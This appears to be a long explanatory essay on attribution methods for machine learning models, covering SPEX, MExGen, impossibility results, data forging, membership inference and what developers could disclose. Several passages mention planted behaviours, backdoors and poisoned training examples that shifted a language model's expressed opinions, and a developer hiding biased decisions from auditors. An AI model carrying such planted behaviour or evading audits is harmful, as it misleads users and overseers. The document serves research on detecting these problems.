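A single score per word can mislead when words work in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier's logit for "positive" is 1 with neither "never" nor "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 2 with both. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The Shapley value of "never" is 1 and that of "fails" is 0, which suggests that "fails" doesn't matter. But the two words interact strongly. Their interaction is the logit with both, minus the logit with each alone, plus the logit with neither, which is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 6.

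An input of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five, which is too many combinations to test. SPEX relies on most interactions being negligible. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each combination of words, then chooses the altered inputs so that a decoding algorithm, of the kind that corrects errors in digital messages, can find the few large terms. This takes about 20,000 queries for 100 words. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the input length, so 1,000 words would need about 30,000.

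On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked text up to about 20% better than methods that score each part separately. Kang and colleagues also used it on a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull it, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values pointed to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

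In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees, which add one condition at a time, learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, its predictions of the model's outputs were about 15 to 25% better than LASSO's. LASSO stopped improving as the number of queries grew, presumably because a linear model can't represent interactions.

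But the trees' interactions may differ from the model's own. Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, corrects for this. It calculates the trees' Shapley values or interactions exactly, then uses the same queries to estimate those of the trees' remaining errors in predicting the model's output. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and another leading method. The correction reliably improves scores of single parts, but for interactions it can add more noise than it removes, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

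These methods all work best when a few interactions dominate, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the top 3 to 5% of interactions almost reproduced language models' outputs on every masked version of an input. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when no small set of interactions dominates.

### When the model returns only text

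ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX need a numerical score from the model. For an answer of several words, this is usually the probability of the original answer given an altered prompt. As described earlier, OpenAI's interface has no direct way to return that probability. So in practice, these methods suit models with downloadable weights, or one-word answers from models that still report probabilities.

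Repeated sampling can in principle estimate token probabilities that the model does not report, and *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this one token at a time. With 100 samples per token, a 50-token answer and 32 altered prompts would require 160,000 samples. The user must also be able to supply the beginning of the answer for the model to continue.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, a method that doesn't need the model's probabilities. MExGen alters the prompt, compares the new answer with the original and uses their similarity score as the number to explain. To save queries, it first scores whole sentences and then splits only the important ones into phrases or words. It needs perhaps ten queries per part.

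They compared several similarity scores on a model whose probabilities they could see. BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words of two texts, gave explanations closest to those based on probabilities. They then explained summaries written by a larger model, Flan-UL2, whose interface returned only text. Removing the parts that MExGen ranked highest changed the summaries slightly more than removing those chosen by PartitionSHAP, an existing method based on Shapley values. MExGen scored 21.3 against PartitionSHAP's 20.0 on one dataset and 31.7 against 30.7 on another, where higher is better.

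In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners judged the explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on probabilities. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the participants couldn't see what the model had used. In their literature survey, Madsen and colleagues treat usefulness to people and accuracy about the model as separate tests, and note that explanations that are easier to understand may reflect the model less well.

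Generating a new answer for every altered prompt is expensive, and a small change to the prompt can change the answer a lot. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) therefore queries the closed model only once. A small open model then calculates how likely that answer would be under each altered prompt. Picov and Goru labelled the five words they thought most influential in each of 50 exam questions answered by GPT-4o mini, and compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which generates new text for each altered prompt. Both methods used 60 altered prompts. RoPE-LIME's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE.

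Those numbers overstate how well both methods work. On another measure, the chance that a labelled word ranks above an unlabelled one, RoPE-LIME scored 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, while guessing would score 0.5. The labels also record which words people expect to matter, and the word scores come entirely from the stand-in model, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that GPT-4o mini had relied on those words.

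Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train a small model on many prompts and responses from the target. It learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and a second small network learns from it to pick out the prompt sentences behind a given response sentence. After training, explaining a response takes no more queries to the target. Rezaee and colleagues also asked five language models to rank the prompt sentences for answers by GPT-4o mini, and the sentence their method ranked first was among the models' top choices 64 to 75% of the time. They describe their attribution as observational rather than causal, and agreement between models shows only that an explanation is plausible.

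| Method | Output needed | Queries to the target per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Probability or label | 5,000 in the timing test |
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | Logit, or probability of the original answer | About 20,000 for 100 parts |
| ProxySPEX | Logit, or probability of the original answer | About a tenth as many as SPEX |
| MExGen | Text | About 10 per part |
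| RoPE-LIME | Text | 1 |
| Method of Rezaee and colleagues | Text | None after training |

### Inputs that nobody would write

The altered inputs can be unnatural. A reviewer wouldn't write "Handsome unfulfilling drama," and the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary reviews. *Noiser* (2025) attributes this problem to text being discrete, so that the smallest possible change is a whole word or token, and adds small amounts of noise instead. But this noise has to be added to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, and a text interface doesn't accept those. Someone with only a text interface can reduce the problem by deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, or by changing only a few parts at a time, as MExGen does.

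The scores also depend on what replaces a missing part. Suppose the classifier gives the film review a probability of 0.82, which falls to 0.60 when the user deletes "handsome", to 0.20 when they replace it with "ugly", and to 0.80 when they replace it with "beautiful". The word's score is then 0.22, 0.62 or 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences instead of inserting a placeholder, and call this a design choice. Each score measures something different, so the user should say which one they mean. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier is sensitive to descriptions of looks should try "ugly", while someone who suspects that it reacts to the exact word should try "beautiful".

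A developer could also exploit the unnatural inputs. For example, a bank whose model rejects loan applicants because of their postcodes could hide this by adding a detector for incomplete or scrambled applications and scoring those by income alone. Nearly all of LIME's queries would trigger the detector, so LIME would attribute the decisions to income, while real customers still got decisions based on postcodes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that someone could steer an explanation method to hide bad behaviour. An auditor can avoid triggering the detector by sending only realistic applications, such as the same application with two different real postcodes, but can then test fewer kinds of change.

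### Impossibility results

Some limits would remain even if developers were honest and inputs were natural. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Shapley values have both properties. LIME's scores needn't add up to that difference, as the third row of the two-feature table shows.

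Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives an approval probability of 0.2 at a baseline income of £20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of £50,000. Any complete method must give income a score of 0.4, the difference between the two probabilities. But the probability may rise steadily over that range, or it may peak at £40,000 and be falling by £50,000. The score is the same in both cases, even though an extra £1,000 would help the applicant in the first and hurt in the second.

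Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the input, if the class of possible models is rich enough. Someone with only the score can then do no better than guess how the model would respond to a small change. This is a serious objection to reading the scores as advice, but a much less serious one to input attribution in general, because a user with output access can send the application again with an income of £51,000.

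*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. Group scores help, for instance, when two documents in a prompt state the same fact. Neither document may seem to matter alone, as with the two copies of review A, so a score for the pair is more informative. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* likewise calls it unrealistic to treat retrieved documents as independent, since documents found for the same question tend to overlap.

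*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are closely correlated. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. If income and spending rise together, one model may rely mainly on income and another on spending. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. Someone who wants to explain a single deployed model can probably accept this, because they don't need a ranking that stays the same after retraining.

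### Where the word got its weight

Suppose LIME gives "handsome" the highest score in the film review, and the classifier does treat the word as strong evidence of a positive review. The classifier may have learned this from 40 warm reviews that used the word and were labelled correctly, or from 40 harsh reviews that used it and that an annotator mislabelled as positive. If both training sets led to the same classifier, every input attribution method would return the same scores in both cases, even though only the second set has 40 labels to correct.

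Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case in which a classifier relied on a word because of a misleading pattern in its training data. They had trained it to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues could count these examples because they had the data. An outsider who saw only the LIME scores might still have suspected a problem, since "Posting" is an odd word to rely on. But "handsome" is a reasonable word to find in a positive review, so a high score for it would give an outsider no reason to suspect the labels.

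## Whether outputs can show which training examples mattered

A user cannot learn by querying the model which of the two sets of "handsome" reviews the developer used, or which loss produced the model trained on P and Q. A defender of output-based attribution could reply that these cases are invented, and that different training histories rarely produce the same model in practice.

### Different data, same model

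The small model can come from different data even if the loss stays the same. P has feature 1 and label 2, and Q has feature 2 and label 2.5. With half the squared error as the loss, an example with feature x and label y has a gradient of wx² − xy when the model's weight is w, so the gradients of P and Q add up to 5w − 7. The sum would be the same if their labels were 1 and 3. If every training step uses both examples, the weight therefore follows the same path with either pair of labels, and with λ = 0.5 it ends at 1. But with the original labels, P and Q contribute 0.5 each. With the new ones, the model fits P perfectly, so P contributes nothing and Q contributes 1.

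Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this kind of substitution forging. They were studying machine unlearning, where a developer removes the effect of someone's data from a model on request. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient. A developer who finds other examples with the same average gradient can list those in the training record instead, and the record will still match every saved checkpoint. Dataset A forges dataset B if every possible record of training on B can be rewritten this way using examples from A. In their first lemma, they prove that if two datasets forge each other with no error, training on either one from the same starting weights can produce the same set of models.

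Forging without error is a strong condition, but Thudi and colleagues also prove a version that allows small errors. If the batches are large enough, a batch from one dataset can almost certainly stand in for a batch from another dataset of the same kind, because the averages over both batches settle near the same value. A developer could then claim to have deleted someone's data while leaving the model unchanged. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be verified only from the process that produced the model and its checkpoints, not from the model or checkpoints themselves. Attribution is affected too, because scoring a training example assumes that the example was in the training data.

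Rass, König and colleagues (2021) prove in *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* that, for a fixed model and a wide range of made-up data, one can construct a loss under which the model's weights are a local optimum. For example, given two nonsense examples with features 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 0, the small model with its weight of 1 outputs 1 and 2, so its errors are 2 and −2. If training had minimised the absolute value of the sum of the errors, |3 − 3w| for a weight w, the best weight would be 1.

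The general construction also starts from the model's errors on the decoy data and builds a measure around them. It works as long as no small change in the weights would shrink all the errors in proportion, which usually requires more examples than weights. Rass and colleagues tested it on a regression with six weights, using decoy labels drawn at random without regard to the inputs. When they refitted the model with the constructed measure, all six weights came out within 0.002 of the originals.

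Rass and colleagues concede that a court would hardly believe a developer who revealed such a strange error measure after the fact, and they do not claim the construction is practical for neural networks. Their argument is strongest when the loss could be anything, and much weaker if an outsider can safely assume it was cross-entropy.

A counting argument also applies whatever the loss. A model stored in k bits cannot identify which of many more than 2^k equally likely training sets produced it. The largest model that OLMoTrace covers has 32 billion weights and was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 0.11 bits per token, far less information than ordinary text contains, so many different collections of text must be compatible with the same weights. This argument concerns the training set as a whole, and a model can still store a few passages almost word for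 word.

### Checking the training record

Forging would be less worrying if a verifier could detect it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) considers a verifier who receives every checkpoint and every batch, repeats each training step and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Even an honest record won't match perfectly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A forger therefore has to keep the mismatch small enough to pass for rounding error.

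Existing forgeries fail this test by a wide margin. Suliman and colleagues trained four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. At standard 32-bit precision, repeating an honest step on the same hardware gave weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded ones. When they used published forging methods to replace every example in a batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was still 100 times the largest honest one.

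Replacing one example in a large batch is harder to detect. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than the mismatch from an honest record. Examples on which the model already had a low loss were the easiest to replace, because their gradients were small. But a developer who wants to hide an example must replace it every time it appears, including early in training, when its loss is usually high. The verifier must also choose the tolerance carefully, because allowing only the mismatch seen on their own processor could lead them to reject an honest record from a different one.

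Suliman and colleagues point out that infinitely many batches may share the same gradient if the inputs can be any real numbers. But a forged image needs pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label, and they conjecture that finding a batch of such images with the same gradient may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. Changing the labels of P and Q was easy because only one weight had to match.

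A complete training record probably comes close to determining which data a real network was trained on. That helps in checking a dishonest developer's claims, but not for someone with output-only access, who has neither the checkpoints nor the batches. That person couldn't distinguish the real dataset from any other that produced a model with the same answers to their questions, even if the weights differed. The experiments with proxy models are consistent with this, since training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs barely improved its attributions.

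### The same recipe, different rankings

Chance also affects which examples matter, even if the outsider knows the data and the loss. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images. They changed either the random starting weights, the order of the data or the batch size, and kept everything else the same. Then they scored every training image for 200 test images and compared the scores between pairs of runs. Each cell gives the rank correlation, followed by the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings, which would be about 10% by chance:

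| Method | Different starting weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04, 19% | 0.05, 17% | 0.12, 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.01, 26% | 0.07, 33% | 0.01, 30% |
| TracIn | 0.83, 56% | 0.95, 79% | 0.94, 75% |
| Representer points | 0.91, 62% | 0.98, 84% | 0.98, 80% |

Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe all these methods as extremely sensitive, which seems overstated for the last two. The result for leave-one-out retraining is the most troubling, because researchers often treat its answers as correct and judge the other methods against them. The task may partly explain this result. The networks classified at least 95% of images correctly, so removing one image in a thousand probably changed very little, and the ranking may have been mostly noise.

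Stable methods aren't necessarily accurate. Representer points were among the most stable methods but among the worst at finding deliberately poisoned training examples. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging each method's scores over several trained models, which made the scores much more stable.

Reinforcement learning adds further randomness. In the experiment that planted a behaviour in a language model, Nautiyal trained the model three times with identical settings. The strength of the behaviour, measured on 20 prompts, was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. After controlling for the fluency of the sampled answers, ranking them by gradient direction beat chance in the second and third runs, while ranking them by gradient size beat chance in the first and third. Sampling new answers from the same trained model could also change the result. For the second run's model, it lowered the score for gradient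 direction from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Results are better in other settings. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines models for tabular data that learn from synthetic training tasks. The stability of the rankings across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Adding up the scores of all tasks from the same source raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. An outsider might therefore do better to ask which source mattered than which example did. But two methods could each give stable rankings and still rank the training data differently.

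*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that one should define what an attribution should measure before choosing how to estimate it. The choice of what to measure matters in a small regression problem from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who look at the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Removing one example shifted the average output most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models' outputs vary much more. A method that reported only averages would have missed the second example's main effect.

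A single number may not be enough to rank examples. *f-INE* describes two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but a developer who retrains once would do better to remove the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second.

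The paper defines influence using a statistical test. Suppose a developer trains many models with an example and many without it. The more easily one can tell from a model's loss on the test input which group it belongs to, the more influential the example is. When training consists of many similar steps, the losses in the two groups approach bell curves of equal width, and the influence is the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations. If the distance is 1, a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would detect the example's removal only 26% of the time. The paper's algorithm estimates this distance from a single training run. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it found poisoned examples that had changed the opinions the model expressed. But it uses gradients from every training step, which only the developer can record.

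*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes noise in training from noise in the attribution method, such as the random projections in TRAK. An outsider can average away noise in the method by running it repeatedly, but the uncertainty from training noise remains because the outsider has only one deployed model to explain.

### Finding out whether an example was used

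Someone who doesn't know the training data must first establish that an example was part of it. Membership inference tries to do this by querying the model. The simplest version checks whether the model's loss on the example is below a threshold, since models usually fit their training examples better than others. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) presents a stronger test, which compares how likely the observed loss is with and without the example in the training data.

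Carlini and colleagues also object to judging these tests by their average accuracy. Suppose a test recognises 30% of training examples and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 candidate reviews were in the training set, it would flag 30 of those and 495 others. They therefore measure how many training examples a test finds when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of the others. By this standard, most earlier tests did poorly, and theirs was ten times more powerful.

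In practice, an outsider can't measure the rate of false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would require knowing how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on the example. Outsiders can't train a version without it because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure.

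The usual substitute is to run the test on texts that the model cannot have been trained on, such as articles written after its training ended. But newer articles differ from older ones in other ways, so a test that seems to detect training data may only be detecting the age of the articles. Unpublished drafts of a book avoid the difference in age, but publishing the book may have led to reviews and quotations that entered the training set. The test could then flag the published version as training data even if the model was never trained on the book.

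Recent results on language models are weak even under controlled conditions. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, so the researchers could check which texts were in the training set. They matched these with unseen texts that had a similar vocabulary and, where possible, a similar date and quality. A classifier that used only the words, not the model, did no better than chance, which suggests the matching worked. They then evaluated 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

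The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, and guessing would give 0.5. For pre-training text, the best of the simple tests averaged 0.59. Detection was easier in a later training stage, mainly because of a collection of maths problems. It also became easier as models grew, but only up to 13 billion parameters. When Shi and colleagues used training and unseen texts that didn't match, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, so a high score on badly matched texts is weak evidence that a test can detect training text.

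Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often raise false alarms on unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. The tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them it trained on. Someone whose review resembles fifty others would have trouble proving that the developer had used theirs.

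Owners can get stronger evidence if they prepare in advance. Zhang, Das and colleagues describe a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After the model's release, the publisher compares the model's loss on the article's number with its loss on 999 other randomly chosen numbers. If the developer didn't train on the article, its number has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. Watermarks work on the same principle. Getting a model to reproduce a long passage can also provide convincing evidence. The number test requires the model's loss on text the user supplies, which commercial interfaces generally don't return.

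The outputs may also contain less evidence than the weights do. To test whether a whole dataset was used in training, *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a classifier's internal representation of each keyword aligns with each class. On average, this worked better than three tests based on outputs, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Even perfect membership inference would not show which training examples affected a prediction. In terms of the definition in *f-INE*, membership inference tests whether training on an example changed the loss on that same example, while attribution tests whether it changed the output on a different input. A model may memorise a strange review that has no effect on its prediction for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Conversely, if 40 reviews together taught the classifier to treat "handsome" as positive,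 each may be hard to detect, and removing any one may barely change the prediction, even though the group explains it.

### What developers could disclose

No method can recover facts that the outputs don't determine, but the developer has many of those facts and could release some of them. The options differ in which missing ingredient they supply:

| Disclosure | What it supplies | What the outsider still lacks |
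|---|---|---|
| Training loss and penalty | The rule for calculating importance weights | Last-layer features and often the examples |
| Gradients recorded during training | Loss derivatives and features, in compressed form | An explanation of chance differences between runs |
| Attribution scores on request | The result of the calculation | A way to check it |
| A classifier that predicts from examples | A known weight for each example consulted | An explanation of the original network |
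| A summary of the training data | Part of the list of candidate examples | Individual examples, labels and the loss |

Publishing the loss is probably the easiest option. Rass and colleagues recommend announcing the error measure and the training algorithm in advance, so that nobody can invent convenient ones later. This could take a single line for an ordinary classifier, but the developer of a language model would have to describe every training stage, including how it scored answers in reinforcement learning. That is far more work, and the details may be valuable to a competitor.

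A developer can also save the gradients that training computes anyway. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) records a compressed gradient for each example during fine-tuning, along with statistics for approximating the Hessian and the name of the source file. Each gradient already contains the loss derivative, so someone with these records doesn't need to know the loss. Saving these records added 2.6% to fine-tuning time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for the best existing tool.

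Resource use is therefore a weak reason for a developer not to keep such records, at least for fine-tuning. In its simplest setting, the tool stores 2 kilobytes per example. At that rate, records for the 3.2 billion documents behind the largest model that OLMoTrace covers would take about 6.4 terabytes, although Nautiyal did not test the tool on pre-training at that scale.

Access to gradients removes the problem of the unknown loss, but attribution has other difficulties, so the benefit is less certain. On a small transformer, the scores reached an LDS of 0.64, matching the best existing tool. On a model with 160 million parameters, retraining was so noisy that no method was clearly better than the others. The scores were also no better than simpler measures at finding planted backdoors or wrong labels.

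Nautiyal suggests that the records could help with Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which concerns logs kept by organisations that deploy high-risk systems. These logs would not automatically be public. A developer also has good reason not to publish the gradients, since they contain information about the examples they came from.

Instead of releasing the ingredients, a developer could calculate the scores for its users. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, do the expensive part before any query arrives:

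1. Start from the trained weights and give one training example slightly more weight in the loss.
2. Take a few hundred training steps and store the change in the model's weights.
3. Repeat with slightly less weight on the example.
4. When a user asks about an output, run the model with each of the two stored changes. The difference between the results, divided by the difference in the example's weight, is its score.

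As the number of steps grows, the score approaches the influence-function estimate. The user never sees the loss, the weights or the data. On a network for handwritten digits with 110,000 parameters, the method reached an LDS of 0.49, comparable to the best alternatives. Its correlation with the effect of removing single examples was only about 0.02, also comparable to the best alternatives.

This would be difficult to scale, because each example needs its own stored weight changes and each query requires two runs of the model per example. It makes more sense for a small number of large sources. Ma and Nyarko have in mind a developer that pays a publisher such as the *New York Times* according to how much its articles affect the answers. With 100 publishers, a query would take 200 runs of the model instead of billions.

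Paying contributors according to influence scores would create new problems. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) notes that a few texts with unusually large gradients can dominate the scores, partly because a text's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that when several organisations trained a model together, one participant could greatly raise its own score by adding a little synthetic data, without making the model less accurate. A developer might reasonably hesitate to base payments on scores that contributors can manipulate. It might also prefer not to give publishers scores they could use in court.

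Another approach is to change the model so that it predicts directly from training examples. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) pass the hidden features of a trained network to a simpler classifier, such as one that lets the nearest training examples vote. When classifying reviews, if three of the five nearest examples are positive and two are negative, the prediction is positive, and the user can see all five. Each example has one vote, with no hidden importance weight. A user who shows that one of the three positive examples has the wrong label can overturn the decision.

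These classifiers were mostly about as accurate as the original networks across seven language models and two tasks: detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Between 12% and 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and some of those favoured the simpler classifier. So accuracy is not a strong reason to reject this approach for classification, though a vote among examples can't be used to generate a chatbot's answers.

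Su and colleagues stress that the explanation applies to the new classifier and not to the original network, which may give a different answer. The explanation is also incomplete because the network learned its features from the same training examples, so removing a review from the vote doesn't undo its effect on which reviews count as near. The method only works if users may see the examples, which rules it out for private medical records.

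The training data summaries under the EU AI Act give much less information. They can help an outsider who wants to train a proxy or search for matching text, especially if a summary names a dataset that anyone can download. They can't show whether a particular review was kept after the developer's filtering, what label it had or how often it was used in training. They also don't show which examples mattered, since a source that makes up half the data may have little effect on a given prediction.

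Developers have several reasons not to disclose more about their training data. The data may contain personal information or belong to someone else. Zhang, Das and colleagues list lawsuits against Stability AI, GitHub and OpenAI over the use of such data, and a full list of training examples would make it easier to bring more. Rass and colleagues describe a case where secrecy seems legitimate, in which the operator of a power or water network wants an outside analyst to study a model of its system without learning the details of the real one. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, so full disclosure is possible, but the institute doesn't face the same commercial pressures.

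Some of these objections apply to publishing the record but not to letting a verifier inspect it. The verifier in the forging experiments needs the complete record, but could examine it confidentially and then recalculate a sample of the developer's attribution scores. Thudi and colleagues also suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer supplies evidence that it ran a stated algorithm correctly. Either method would let a user rely on a score without seeing the data, if the developer had started keeping records before training the model.
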